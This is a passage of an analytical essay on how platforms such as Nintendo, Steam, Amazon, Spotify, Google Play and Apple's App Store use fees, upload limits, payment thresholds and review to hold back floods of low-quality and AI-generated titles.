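Control over supply also gave Nintendo power over shops. In April 1991, it agreed to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states that it had fixed the retail price of its console between 1987 and 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Nintendo Agrees to Settle FTC Charges* (1991) reports allegations that Nintendo wanted shops to charge at least $99.99, threatened to slow deliveries to those that cut prices by as little as 6 cents, and pressed retailers to inform on one another. Nintendo denied wrongdoing and said it had settled to keep its customers' goodwill.

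In a settlement over console prices, Nintendo paid the states $4.75 million and sent console buyers $5 coupons for game cartridges. *States of NY and Md. v. Nintendo of America, Inc* (Sweet, 1991), the ruling that approved the settlement, also describes a five-year order that barred Nintendo from pressuring retailers on price. The states estimated, and their expert confirmed, that the console would have sold for at least $94.95 without that pressure, so each buyer had overpaid by up to $5.04. About 21 million people had bought one, for a total overcharge of up to $106 million. Only about five million of them qualified for coupons, worth $25 million if all were used. The FTC's own order added no further penalty, according to MuckRock's *The People Versus Mario*.

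The settlement dealt with retail prices and did not change the cap, the exclusivity clause or the lock. But the alleged threats would have worked only because shops couldn't get Nintendo's products from anyone else. Nintendo had gained that position partly through the restrictions it defended as protection against bad games.

### Why a platform turns away publishers who would pay

Nintendo gave up royalties from some of the developers it shut out. *Quantity vs. Quality and Exclusion by Two-Sided Platforms* (Hagiu, 2009) explains why exclusion can still be profitable. In its model, buyers care about both the number of products on a platform and their average quality.

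In an invented example, a million people are thinking of buying a console. Each values it at $1 for every available game, plus $100 multiplied by the share of games that are good. With ten good games, the console is worth $110 to each of them. If the owner admits 30 poor games as well, only a quarter of the 40 games are good, and the value falls to $65. The poor games would have to bring in more than $45 million in royalties to make up for the loss. If buyers cared less about average quality, so that the $100 became $20, admitting the poor games would raise the console's value from $30 to $45, and the owner should admit everyone.

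The result depends on why buyers care about average quality. Someone who can tell beforehand which ten games are good can ignore the other 30. The average matters to buyers who choose blindly, or who judge a console by whichever game they happen to try. Excluding poor games is therefore most useful when buyers can't judge quality before they buy, and better reviews or recommendations weaken the case for it. The platform owner must also be able to recognise poor games, or set a rule, such as a cap on releases, that gives publishers a reason to hold them back.

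*When Does a Platform Create Value by Limiting Choice?* (Casadesus-Masanell and Halaburda, 2014) gives a different reason to limit choice, which applies even when every product is good. People often enjoy a game more if their friends have it too, because they can play together or exchange tips. With hundreds of games available, friends may all buy different ones, and a smaller selection makes their choices more likely to overlap. This reasoning fits games played with others better than guidebooks, whose readers gain little from owning the same one.

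Boudreau and Hagiu's *Platform Rules* describes platform owners as private regulators that use legal, technical and informational tools as well as prices. Nintendo used all of these through its licence, chip, seal and cartridge prices. Unlike a public regulator, which is supposed to serve the public, Nintendo had to serve its shareholders, so its rules benefited buyers only where the two groups' interests coincided.

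Platform owners can also raise quality without excluding so many developers. Huang, Lyu and Xu consider subsidies for good developers and games made by the owner as ways to do this (summarised in Maryland Smith, 2021). Nintendo made its own games from the start, so players could count on a few good titles each year whatever its licensees produced.

### From cartridges to crowded download stores

By around 2000, Nintendo had relaxed some of its terms. The Game Boy contract had no annual cap or exclusivity clause, though publishers still needed approval and paid in advance. Competition is a likely reason. In February 1991, Sega published two of the ten bestselling video games in the United States, and a publisher that could turn to another console could ask Nintendo for better terms.

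The same contract prohibited publishers from distributing their games electronically. Console makers later opened download stores, which removed the need for cartridges and therefore for the minimum order and the letter of credit. They also made it easier for small developers to join. In 2013, for instance, Microsoft announced that independent developers could release games on its Xbox One without a separate publisher.

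The PlayStation Store and the eShop on Nintendo's Switch console are still closed platforms. Developers have to sign a contract and pass technical checks, and the locks are far stronger than 10NES. Yet both stores have filled up with cheap, nearly identical games. Some of the PlayStation games sell mainly because they award a full set of trophies, the badges that players collect on their profiles, within a few minutes. A careless game can pass the checks if it runs without errors and contains nothing offensive. Such games filled the stores after console makers gave up prepaid cartridges and caps but kept the lock and the approval process. This suggests that the limits on quantity had kept them out, though games also became much cheaper to make over the same period.

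Console makers have since added rules against repetition. In 2025, Nintendo limited how many bundles publishers could sell in its stores in Japan and the rest of Asia, because sellers were using them to give old games new listings. Sony has warned publishers not to submit games that merely repeat one another, and in early 2026 it removed the catalogue of ThiGames, a prolific publisher of such games.

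Rules like these work best when a seller changes only the title and a few pictures. A seller with a generator can give every copy new artwork, a new story and slightly different rules, which makes it hard to say which products count as repeats. Removing a publisher's whole catalogue avoids that problem by punishing the publisher, but it achieves little if the publisher can open another account under a new name.

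## Entry fees, upload limits and payment thresholds

Rules against repetitive games work only if someone can tell which games are repeats. Fees, upload limits and payment rules don't require anyone to inspect a game, because they change what a producer can expect to gain from releasing another one, whatever it contains.

### What a listing fee keeps out

Leaving aside the cost of discovery, a producer releases a title if its expected revenue exceeds the production cost plus the fee. Suppose a small game is expected to earn its maker $350, and the store charges $100 to list it. If the game costs $2,000 to make, its maker doesn't release it. If it costs $20, its maker releases it and expects a profit of $230. The fee affects neither decision, since the first maker wouldn't release the game even if listing were free, and the second would pay a fee of up to $330. The fee keeps out only games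 that cost between $250 and $350 to make.

Over time the fee matters much more, because newcomers share the same buyers. If players spend $3.5 million a year on such games, split evenly among the 10,000 on sale, each game earns $350. More makers then enter until a game earns only what it costs to make and list. The table shows how many games come out each year at that point.

| Cost of making a game | No fee | $100 fee | $500 fee |
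|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1,750 | 1,667 | 1,400 |
| $20 | 175,000 | about 29,000 | about 6,700 |
| Nothing | No limit | 35,000 | 7,000 |

When games cost almost nothing to make, an entry fee is nearly the only barrier to releasing one. A $100 fee removes about one title in twenty when a game costs $2,000 to make, and five in six when it costs $20.

But the fee screens games by expected profit, not quality. A carefully made game might cost $2,800 to make and be expected to earn $3,000, a profit of $200. A fee of $331, just enough to deter the maker of the $20 game, would keep out the carefully made one too. Anderson and de Palma's tax on junk mail has the same weakness.

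A store can make its fee fall more heavily on games that are unlikely to sell by refunding it when a game succeeds. If the store returns the $100 fee once a game reaches $1,000 in sales, a developer whose game has a 5 per cent chance of getting there pays $95 on average, and one whose game has an 80 per cent chance pays $20. The $75 difference is small, but it grows with the fee. With a $2,500 fee, the averages would be $2,375 and $500, though both developers would still need the full $2,500 in advance.

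### How Steam arrived at $100

In 2012, after years of choosing Steam's games by hand, Valve opened Greenlight to get the community's help in selecting them (Valve, 2012). Developers posted pictures and a description, and users voted for the games they wanted in the store. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve confirm Steam Direct publishing fee*, a developer paid $100 once and could then submit any number of games.

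Voting frustrated good developers without keeping bad games out. In GamesBeat's *For a small developer, even a poorly curated Steam Direct beats Greenlight*, a small studio complains of the uncertainty and says that "absolute garbage games" got through. Another studio, Digital Homicide, sued a group of users for $18 million after they campaigned to have its games removed from Steam (Fortune, 2017).

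Steam Greenlight would be even harder to run today. Voters judged a game by its page, which an AI generator can now produce in minutes. To keep up with the games that reached Steam in November 2026, they would have had to look at about 175 new pages a day.

Steam Direct replaced Greenlight on 13 June 2017. A new developer fills in bank and tax forms and passes an identity check, and Valve's staff install each game to confirm that it runs and matches its description (MyBroadband, 2017). The developer pays $100 for every game. A studio that had been releasing twenty games for a single $100 payment would now pay $2,000, while a beginner with one game would pay the same as before and no longer have to collect votes.

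Valve set the fee for publishing through Steam Direct at $100 after considering fees of up to $5,000. It explained that it had been leaning towards about $500 until developers challenged it to justify any fee higher than the minimum (Kerr, 2017, *Valve will charge devs $100 to publish games through Steam Direct*). Valve said the fee was meant to reduce "noise in the submission pipeline". It decided to keep the fee low and rely on the store's recommendation system to sort the games. Its staff had also told GamesBeat that Valve didn't want the power to pick winners and losers.

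The terms have barely changed since. Valve's *Steam Direct Fee* states that the $100 isn't refundable, but that Valve adds it to the developer's payment after the game has brought in $1,000. Inflation has meanwhile cut the fee's real value by about a quarter.

### What the fee kept out

Steam's yearly release counts show how well the same fee worked as games became cheaper to make. The 2014 and 2026 figures are from the tracking site SteamDB, as reported in Indie Tooling's *Steam passed 30,000 new games this year. Most of them won't matter* (2026). The 2016 figure is also from SteamDB, as reported in Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026). The others are from GaugeDB's *How many games are released on Steam each year*, which counts the games in its own catalogue and gets slightly different totals.

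| Year | New games | How games got in |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,711 | Greenlight |
| 2016 | 4,645 | Greenlight |
| 2017 | 6,267 | Steam Direct from June |
| 2018 | 8,034 | Steam Direct |
| 2019 | 7,746 | Steam Direct |
| 2020 | 9,310 | Steam Direct |
| 2021 | 10,845 | Steam Direct |
| 2022 | 11,756 | Steam Direct |
| 2023 | 13,613 | Steam Direct |
| 2024 | 18,156 | Steam Direct |
| 2025 | 21,187 | Steam Direct |
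| 2026, to 4 December | 30,527 | Steam Direct |

Releases had already nearly tripled in two years under Greenlight, before Steam Direct began. Growth then slowed, and releases fell slightly in 2019. Growth sped up again in 2024, although the fee stayed the same. In November 2026 alone, 5,253 games came out, more than in all of 2016.

AI probably explains much of the recent rise but less of the jump in 2024, when AI was still poor at building games. Several developers in *Is building games faster really better* (2026), a discussion among users of the free game engine Godot, credit better free tools and tutorials instead. Whatever the cause, the fee held releases to around 10,000 a year only while games were hard to make.

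Many developers paid the fee for games that earned very little. GamesRadar+'s *Over 5,000 games released on Steam this year didn't make enough money* (2025) reports estimates by the analytics site Gamalytic for nearly 13,000 games released in 2025. More than 5,000 had earned less than $100, and more than 8,000 had earned less than $1,000, the point at which Valve returns the fee. By these estimates, about three in five had not earned enough for the fee to be returned. PC Gamer (2025) puts the share below $1,000 at 40 per cent, but that looks like the share below $100. Some of these games will have passed $1,000 since.

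Estimates of the typical game's revenue vary widely. Game Dev Report cites a Gamalytic median of $318 for games released in 2025, while Indie Tooling cites a study by Totally Human Media that puts the median for 2026 at about $1,728. Shovelware can be profitable even at the lower figure. Valve normally keeps 30 per cent of sales, so a game with $318 in sales earns its maker about $223. Someone who spent $20 making it would have a profit of about $100 after paying the fee.

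The games that earned less than $100 don't fit the screening rule, which predicts that nobody would release them. Their makers either expected to earn more or weren't doing it for the money. A hobbyist may pay $100 to see their own game on Steam, as other people pay to run a marathon. A fee has little effect on such people until they can't afford it.

Steam's fee probably kept out producers who release titles by the hundred and expect a few dollars from each. The romance author who released more than 200 novels in a year paid Amazon nothing to list them, whereas 200 games on Steam would have cost her $20,000. In 2025, Steam added about 21,000 games and Amazon about 3.1 million ebooks. Apple, which charges developers $99 a year for any number of apps, added about 600,000. The stores that charge more for releasing many titles added fewer of them, as expected if fees deter mass production, but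 books, apps and games differ in too many other ways for this to prove much.

Some of the additional games found players. According to SteamDB figures cited in the Godot discussion, releases rose by 32 per cent between 2023 and 2024, while games with at least 500 user reviews rose by 19 per cent, from 1,167 to 1,391. A much higher fee might have kept out some of those 224 extra successes as well as the thousands of failures. But new games as a group may be earning less. Indie Tooling reports that Steam's revenue grew 14.5 per cent to $11.1 billion in the first half of 2026, while the share going to games released in the same year fell from 27 to 21 per cent. That implies a drop from about $2.6 billion to $2.3 billion, though fewer big releases could also explain it.

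### Would a higher fee work?

In late 2026 game submissions overwhelmed Valve's staff. Popa (2026), in *Valve cancels February's Steam Next Fest as game reviews take 12 days*, reports that a flood of new games forced Valve to cancel its regular showcase of demos. According to Valve's *An update on February 2027 Next Fest* (2026), the cancellation gives the company time to make improvements. Output Lag's *Steam Next Fest February 2027 is cancelled* (2026) reports that Valve plans to add reviewers and bring the event back in June.

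These delays occurred even though the review mostly checks that a game launches and follows Steam's policies, according to Techdirt's *AI Could Create A Massive Problem For Valve's Steam*. In November 2026, Valve began asking developers to run their game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve cracks down on Steam game submission process*. The change should reduce broken submissions, but it speeds up approval for everyone, including makers of shovelware that runs properly. Valve has refused to decide which tools developers can use, according to PC Gamer's *Valve admits Steam has an AI slop and cloning problem*, so it has no plans to reject games for using AI.

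The delays revived the argument for a higher fee. In Japan, *Steamへのリリース手数料、25倍の約40万円にすべき* (稲川, 2026) reported a discussion between two people from the independent games business about options that included raising the fee 25-fold, to about $2,500. Chet Faliszek, a former Valve writer, objects that successful developers have forgotten what starting out was like. "You can't just charge everybody $3,000," he argues in GamesRadar+'s *Steam's AI slop problem shouldn't be fixed by making it harder*, and he expects the greatest loss outside Western countries. Valve could charge less in poorer countries, but bulk publishers would then have a reason to register there.

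Refunding the fee once a game sells enough would reduce the burden on developers, but a large refundable fee invites fraud. A developer who buys $1,000 worth of copies of their own game gets about $700 back and loses Valve's 30 per cent. Losing $300 this way is worthwhile to recover a $2,500 fee, though not a $100 one. To make the fraud unprofitable, the sales needed for a refund must exceed the fee divided by 0.3, which is $333 for a $100 fee and about $8,300 for a $2,500 fee. According to Game Dev Report, only 23.4 per cent of the games released in 2025 earned more than $5,000, so at least three quarters of developers would never get their $2,500 back. Valve can withhold payments it identifies as fraudulent, but identifying them would again require it to investigate individual games.

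A fee that rises with each title would be easier on beginners. A publisher might pay $100 for its first game in a year and $2,500 for its tenth. Rising fees and upload limits both work only if a publisher can't reset its count by registering again.

### Upload limits and cheap accounts

Under a limit of *L* titles per account, anyone who wants to release more has to get another account. If an account costs *a* to obtain, including time and any paperwork, the limit adds *a*/*L* to the cost of each title. For Nintendo's early licensees, *L* was five games a year and *a* was high, since an unknown company couldn't easily get a second licence.

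Amazon's limit is far looser. In September 2023, after complaints about generated books, it limited authors on its Kindle publishing service to three new titles a day. It said that it hadn't seen a surge in publishing and that the change would affect few people. The limit still allows 1,095 books a year, well above the output of the author of 200 novels a year. At that rate, about 2,800 accounts could have uploaded every ebook that Amazon added in 2025.

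If getting another Kindle account takes $50 worth of trouble, perhaps to use a relative's name and bank details, Amazon's limit of three books a day adds less than 5 cents to the cost of each book over a year of maximum uploads. Cutting the limit to 12 books a year would raise that to about $4, which would still deter only producers who expect almost nothing from each title. It would also restrict a few fast human writers. Amazon's rule of one account per person matters more than the exact limit, because producers can get around any limit if Amazon can't tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

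Amazon's upload limit may have stopped people from uploading hundreds of books in a day, a volume that would have made it hard for Amazon to catch problems. Amazon hasn't published figures on how many accounts reached the limit. The number of new ebooks on Amazon more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, so the limit didn't prevent the flood.

Google tried to make each release harder instead. It charges developers a one-time fee of $25, which covers any number of apps. In November 2023 it announced that developers with new personal accounts would have to test an app with at least 20 users for 14 days in a row before publishing it. It later reduced the minimum to 12 users. Registered organisations are exempt.

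The rule makes sense because a generator can write an app but can't supply 12 people to try it. But testers only have to sign up, not like the app, and developers soon began exchanging tests in online groups or paying for testers. The two-week wait doesn't slow bulk producers much, since they can test 50 apps at once and still publish 50 every two weeks. The rule is harder on beginners who have no friends with Android devices.

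Google Play hasn't had a surge of new apps like the one in Apple's store, and the testing rule may help explain the difference. But the decline on Google Play began in 2020, more than three years before Google introduced the rule. Google also tightened its review of apps during those years.

### Paying only for work that finds an audience

A platform can also reduce what shovelware earns without restricting entry. Valve did this on a small scale in 2017. Some developers were making money from bad games through trading cards, digital collectibles that players receive for playing and can sell to one another. As GamesBeat reported, Valve changed the cards to reduce what developers could earn from such games.

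Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months, a threshold that applies to its whole catalogue. Spotify said that tens of millions of tracks were below this level and earned an average of three cents a month, and that 99.5 per cent of streams went to tracks above it. It divides the money the excluded tracks would have earned among the eligible ones rather than keeping it.

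At roughly $3 per 1,000 streams, the rule costs a track's owner at most about $3 a year. A musician with ten obscure songs loses less than $30 and pays nothing in advance. Someone with 100,000 generated tracks that each get 500 streams a year loses about $150,000. A payment threshold therefore hits bulk producers much harder than beginners. A flat fee per title also falls hardest on people who release many.

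The threshold doesn't help if the listeners are fake. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using automated accounts to play hundreds of thousands of generated songs on several streaming services. They alleged that his accounts could at one point produce about 660,000 streams a day, or 241 million a year. If all those streams were on Spotify, they could lift about 240,000 tracks above its minimum. Because streams can be faked, Spotify also requires a minimum number of different listeners and fines distributors for tracks with obviously fake streams.

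#### A bonus for works that earn enough

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, asks whether a platform that can't detect AI should go further and pay extra for works that earn more than a set amount. In the model, creators and consumers have the same spread of tastes. A creator can make one work to their own taste at a cost *c*, or have AI make one for nothing. The AI's output is random and leans towards some tastes at the expense of others. Where *p* is the share of consumers with a given taste and *q* is the amount of work that suits it, each such work earns its creator

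(1 − γ)(*p*/*q*)^α

γ is the platform's share of revenue, and α measures how quickly earnings fall as more works compete for the same taste. Generated works crowd the tastes that the AI serves well and push earnings down there. Works for neglected tastes become scarce and earn more, so high revenue is a clue that the AI couldn't easily have made the work. The platform pays a bonus *w* to any work whose revenue reaches a threshold *v*, and this makes it worthwhile for some people to create by hand again.

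One of Chaimanowong's examples splits the audience into two equal halves, with 90 per cent of the AI's output suiting the first half. The platform keeps 85 per cent of revenue, α is one half and *c* is 0.15. If the platform pays no bonus, the formulas imply that about 95 per cent of creators use AI and only 14 per cent of works suit the second half. The most profitable bonus is about 0.09. With it, 20 per cent of creators work by hand, 28 per cent of works suit the second half, and the platform's profit rises by about 2 per cent. About three in ten bonuses are wasted from the platform's point of view, because they go to generated works that happened to suit the second half.

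If the AI's output is a little more varied, with 20 per cent suiting the second half, the platform does best to pay no bonus and let everyone use AI. The case for a bonus is stronger when AI models learn from the platform's own content. Chaimanowong simulated ten rounds in which each new model trained on the works from the previous round. Without a bonus, most works ended up between the two tastes that consumers had. The best bonus tested raised the platform's total profit over the ten rounds from 7.60 to 8.19.

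The model is less useful against shovelware than these results suggest. It limits each creator to one work, which rules out bulk uploads. In the example above, each generated work has a one in ten chance of suiting the neglected taste and earning the bonus. A producer who could upload 10,000 works for free would therefore expect about 1,000 bonuses, at least until the extra works pushed revenue below the threshold. The model also assumes that generated works are as good as human ones and differ only in whom they suit, so it describes a market with too many similar works rather than one full of careless work.

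The proof that no other payment rule would earn the platform more also requires γ to be no greater than 2α/(1 + α), which is two thirds when α is one half. Chaimanowong's examples set γ at 85 and 90 per cent, far above the 30 to 45 per cent that the paper gives as typical for large platforms. Yuan and colleagues, whom Chaimanowong cites, recommend the opposite approach of charging creators for using AI. They argue that careless creators will otherwise adopt it in large numbers and drive better ones away. Such a charge is easy to collect when the platform supplies the AI tool, but creators can avoid it by using someone else's.

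#### When the reward attracts the flood

In 2019, the free software project curl, whose data transfer program runs on billions of devices, began paying people who reported security flaws. It has since ended the payments. If a report has a 2 per cent chance of earning $1,000, it is worth an average of $20 to the sender, who can generate it for a few cents, but a volunteer may need hours to show that the flaw doesn't exist.

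Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments at the end of January 2026. By his account, they had brought in 87 confirmed flaws for just over $100,000, but the share of reports that were real had dropped from more than 15 per cent to less than 5 per cent in 2025. He had earlier considered charging a fee for each report, refunded if the flaw was real, but thought this too hostile for a project that wants anyone to be able to contribute.

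By April 2026, Stenberg said he was getting fewer worthless reports and many good ones, which kept him busy for hours a day. Ending the payments may have discouraged people who sent reports only for the money. But AI tools also became much better at finding real flaws during the same months, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the payments.

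## Reviewing and removing apps in the mobile stores

Like curl's volunteers, Apple has to check what people send it. When it opened the App Store in July 2008, it decided to inspect each app before anyone could download it. Google opened its Android store three months later and inspected almost nothing in advance. Developers published their own apps, and Google later removed any that broke the rules.

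Apple's approach needs more staff time with every extra submission, and it makes honest developers wait. Google's approach needed staff time only for apps that someone complained about, but users had to put up with bad apps until someone did. Google began scanning automatically for malware in 2012, and by 2015 its staff were looking at apps before release. Android Authority's *Millions of Android apps have disappeared from the Play Store this year* (2025) still attributes the low-quality apps that filled Google Play, as the store is now called, to years of light review. Apple still rejects a larger share of submissions than Google. Surfshark's *Google and Apple removed over 2 million apps in 2025* (2026), which draws on both companies' transparency reports, puts the 2025 rejection rates at 23 per cent for Apple and 8 per cent for Google.

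Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require an app to be finished, run without crashing and match its description and screenshots. As with the console makers' checks, a dull app or one of dozens of copies of the same app can pass.

### Clones, templates and abandoned apps

When Apple first published its App Store review rules in September 2010, it wrote that it didn't need any more fart apps. But reviewing apps did little to stop imitations. After the developer of the hit game *Flappy Bird* withdrew it in February 2014, about 60 clones a day reached the App Store. The store also filled up with abandoned apps, some of which no longer opened on newer phones.

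In September 2016 Apple began clearing outdated apps from the App Store. It immediately removed those that crashed on opening and gave developers of the others 30 days to submit an update. Sensor Tower estimated that 47,300 apps disappeared that October, more than three times the usual monthly number. Appfigures counted 2.2 million apps in the store at the start of 2017 and 2.1 million at the end, the first annual fall. *The Number of Apps in Apple's App Store Declined* (Price, 2018) gives Apple's removals as the likely reason.

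In June 2017 Apple also banned apps made with commercial templates or app-building services. Producers of near-identical apps used these tools, but so did restaurants, churches and sports clubs that couldn't afford a programmer. Two pizzerias might have had apps with the same code, but neither app could replace the other because each took orders for a different restaurant. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress from California, complained to Apple that the ban was too broad.

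Apple softened the rule in December 2017. It would accept a template app if the business submitted it from its own developer account, or if the template company put all its clients into one app, such as a restaurant finder. It then waived its annual fee for American non-profits, schools and government bodies that offered only free apps. In *4.3 Design Spam (Suggestion for Apple)*, an undated post on Apple's developer forum, a developer named André says an Apple reviewer suggested a single container app for his clients, and he objects that brands don't want to share space with competitors.

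The ban on templates worked because apps from the same template share code, which Apple can detect. In the forum thread *Unexpected 4.3 (Spam) rejection for an fully original application*, Apple replied that apps it rejects as spam typically resemble existing ones in compiled code, descriptions and overall concept. Generated copies needn't share code or descriptions, which leaves reviewers with only the concept to compare, and honest competitors often share that too.

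### How Google Play lost almost half its apps

Google's clean-up was much larger. Appfigures counted about 3.4 million apps on Google Play at the start of 2024 and 1.8 million in late April 2025, a fall of 47 per cent. AppBrain's *Number of Android apps on Google Play (Jun 2026)* (2026) gives a similar total of 1.85 million a year later. By then the store was growing again, gaining 66,000 apps and losing 39,400 in May 2026.

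Google told the news site TechCrunch that several measures had contributed, including tougher quality rules, stricter checks on developers' identities, compulsory testing for new accounts and more human review. From the summer of 2024 it banned apps with hardly any content, such as one that only displayed a PDF or offered a single wallpaper. Since February 2025, developers selling in the European Union have also had to publish their names and addresses. Apple's developers faced the same requirement, yet by Appfigures' count the App Store grew slightly, from 1.6 to 1.64 million. (Apple's own total, 2.17 million, is higher.)

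Appfigures also found that the decline on Google Play had started before the new quality rules, and couldn't explain why. Identity checks may partly explain it. A developer who abandoned an app in 2017 is unlikely to respond to a request for documents, so the checks let Google remove old apps without judging their quality.

Google's own removal figures are even larger, but they must measure something else. Surfshark's *Google and Apple delete up to 11,000 apps every day* (2025) cites a total of nearly four million removals in 2024 from Google's transparency report, more than the whole store held that January. If all of those apps had been publicly available, developers would have had to add about 2.4 million new ones for 1.8 million to remain, and they added far fewer. Google may be counting apps that never reached the public or that their developers had already withdrawn.

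In the table, Apple's 2024 figures come from AppleInsider and its 2025 figures from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The numbers of apps that Google blocked come from Google.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions that Apple reviewed | 7.7 million | 9.1 million |
| Submissions that Apple rejected | 1.93 million | 2.09 million |
| Apps that Apple removed | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Apps that Google blocked before release | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
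| Apps that Google removed | nearly 4 million | over 2 million |

Google presents the drop in blocked apps as a sign that its rules are discouraging bad actors. The number would also fall if its checks missed more apps that break the rules, so it can't be used to judge how well the checks work.

### Did the clean-ups help anyone?

Android Central's *Google Play Store just lost a ton of apps* predicts that the smaller store will make good apps easier to find and help the developers who remain. That may be right, but the listing counts don't show whether people found better apps afterwards or whether the remaining developers earned more.

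Demirer and colleagues' download totals offer an indirect check on whether clutter had been hiding new apps. If it had, total downloads of new Android apps might have risen as about 1.6 million apps disappeared, but they stayed roughly level. The figures leave out older apps, though, and many other things changed in those years.

Few people may have seen the removed apps even before they were deleted. Apple's figures make this plausible for its own store. In an average week in 2025, only about 164,000 of its 2.17 million apps, or 8 per cent, appeared among the top ten results of at least 1,000 searches. Deleting an app that almost no one sees can still protect the occasional person who would have installed something broken or unsafe, but it doesn't make other apps easier to find.

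### What Apple rejects

Apple cited its performance rules, which cover unfinished, crashing or misdescribed apps, in 65 per cent of its rejections in 2025, and its design rules, which cover copycats and spam, in 20 per cent. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) counts 371,000 submissions that copied other apps, were spam or misled users, about 4 per cent of all submissions. Most of the reviewers' work therefore concerns other matters.

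Apple hardly ever removes apps as shovelware. Of the 166,899 apps it removed in 2025, 90,608 were removed for fraud and 72,271 in the continuing clean-up of outdated apps. Only 418 were removed for spam and 279 as copycats. Developers appealed against 26,305 removals and won 423 of those appeals. Apple says the success rate is low because most appeals concern illegal or fraudulent apps.

Some developers also change their apps after Apple approves them. A developer may submit a harmless puzzle or calculator, then turn it into a tool for financial fraud. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for this in 2025. In autumn 2026, it put its ban on the practice in a separate guideline, according to *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, an Apple page of notices to developers.

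### The June 2026 rule on crowded categories

Apple has long kept a list of categories in which it doesn't want more apps. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Updated App Store Review Guidelines* (2020) reports that Apple added fortune telling to the list in March 2020. The developer of an astrology app who posted in *My App Rejected 4.3 Design* was told in a rejection message that "we simply have enough of these types of apps". Apple acknowledged in the same message that such features might be useful, so it rejected the app because there were already so many like it.

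Apple rewrote guideline 4.3(b) in June 2026, and MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) prints both versions. Under the old version, Apple rejected apps in crowded categories unless they were unique and of high quality. The new version treats two groups of apps differently.

Apple describes dating, flashlight, sound-effect, wallpaper, simple timer and fortune-telling apps as well established. It won't accept new ones unless they are meaningfully different or better, and it may remove existing ones "if they are not updated, improved, or do not attract customers". It describes drinking games and fart, burp and Kama Sutra apps as mediocre, low-quality or low-effort, and developers who keep submitting these can lose their accounts.

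The threat of expulsion deters bulk producers more than rejection does. Someone who submits 200 burp apps doesn't mind having 150 rejected, but expulsion would remove the other 50 too. Requiring developers to update their apps will probably become less effective at removing neglected ones. An update used to show that somebody still cared about an app, but a coding agent can now update 200 flashlight apps every month.

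### Reviewing 378,000 submissions a week

Apple told Mobilegamer.biz in October that it had reviewed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). The weekly average for 2025 was about 175,000.

At ten minutes each, reviewing 378,000 submissions a week takes 63,000 hours, or 1,575 full-time reviewers with no allowance for holidays, training or second opinions. At the 2025 rate, 729 reviewers would have been enough. Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for the years before the surge, because Apple said during the 2021 trial of Epic Games' lawsuit against it that about 500 reviewers handled 100,000 submissions a week, which works out at 12 minutes each. If Apple still had 500 reviewers in autumn 2026, each submission would get about three minutes.

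At Apple's developer conference in June 2026, chief executive Tim Cook said the company was receiving "well over 1,000 submissions" an hour, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines against apps that ‘do not add value’*. That is consistent with Apple's report that spring of more than 200,000 submissions a week, or about 1,190 an hour. By autumn the rate was 2,250 an hour. People sometimes repeat Cook's figure as 1,000 new apps an hour, but submissions include updates and repeated attempts after a rejection. Sensor Tower's estimate of new apps for the first half of 2026 comes to about 130 an hour.

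Apple gave the average review time as 1.5 days in both the spring and the autumn, with 14 hours for minor updates. Several game studios reported longer waits to Mobilegamer.biz. One had five apps waiting for more than a week, although Google had approved all five within 24 hours. Others reported waits of several weeks. The web developer Matt Birchler describes reviews that take anywhere from a couple of hours to a couple of weeks (*App review needs a reboot*, 2026).

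An average of 1.5 days is compatible with many such cases. If 95 per cent of submissions took one day and the other 5 per cent took 11 days, the average would still be 1.5 days. Five per cent of the 378,000 weekly submissions is 18,900, and about 21,500 new apps came out in an average week of early 2026. Nearly nine in ten new apps could therefore wait 11 days without raising the average above 1.5.

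Apple says it now gives priority to updates of existing apps, which can concentrate delays on new apps. If 320,000 updates and 58,000 new apps arrive each week and staff can handle 370,000 submissions, the backlog grows by 8,000 a week and reaches 40,000 after five weeks. Spread across all submissions, that backlog adds less than a day to each review. If updates always go first, reviewers have time for only 50,000 new apps a week, and a new app waits five or six days. The reports fit this pattern. One mid-sized studio with a five-year-old game had noticed no change in how long its updates took.

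### Admitting junk and rejecting good work

Suppose that an app store receives 25,000 good and 25,000 poor apps in a week, and that its reviewers catch 90 per cent of the poor ones and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the good ones. The store then admits 23,750 good apps and 2,500 poor ones, so about one new app in ten is poor. If generators raise the number of poor submissions to 200,000 and the reviewers' error rates stay the same, the store admits 20,000 poor apps, and nearly half of the new apps are poor.

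To bring the number of poor apps getting through back to 2,500 a week, reviewers would have to catch 98.75 per cent of those submitted. They could spend longer on each app, which the capacity calculation makes unlikely, or reject every app that looks doubtful. The second option would also shut out more good apps, especially those that resemble a popular type.

Users notice when Apple approves a bad app but never hear about the good apps it rejects, so the company is under more pressure to avoid the first mistake. A fake version of the password manager LastPass made the news in 2024, and *The App Store review process needs fixing* (Friedman, 2026) lists it among several scams that passed Apple's review.

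It's hard to know how often Apple rejects good work. In 2025 it approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, but that figure includes both developers who fixed a real fault and developers who only persuaded a reviewer. A small studio told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple had flagged its games as spam because of generic gameplay or visual style, and that reviewers had overlooked its test accounts and notes. The developer who started the forum thread *Guideline 4.3(a)* kept receiving the same standard reply and suspected that no human was reading the answers. These complaints are one-sided, and a reply to a similar one on the forum points out that developers seldom quote the rejection or describe the app, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

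### Removing apps that attract no customers

Apple can measure usage automatically, but removing apps for low usage would penalize new ones, since every app starts without customers. Most new iPhone apps in Demirer and colleagues' data had fewer than ten ratings after three months, so a rule that removed apps with so few ratings would have deleted most new apps and hardly any established ones.

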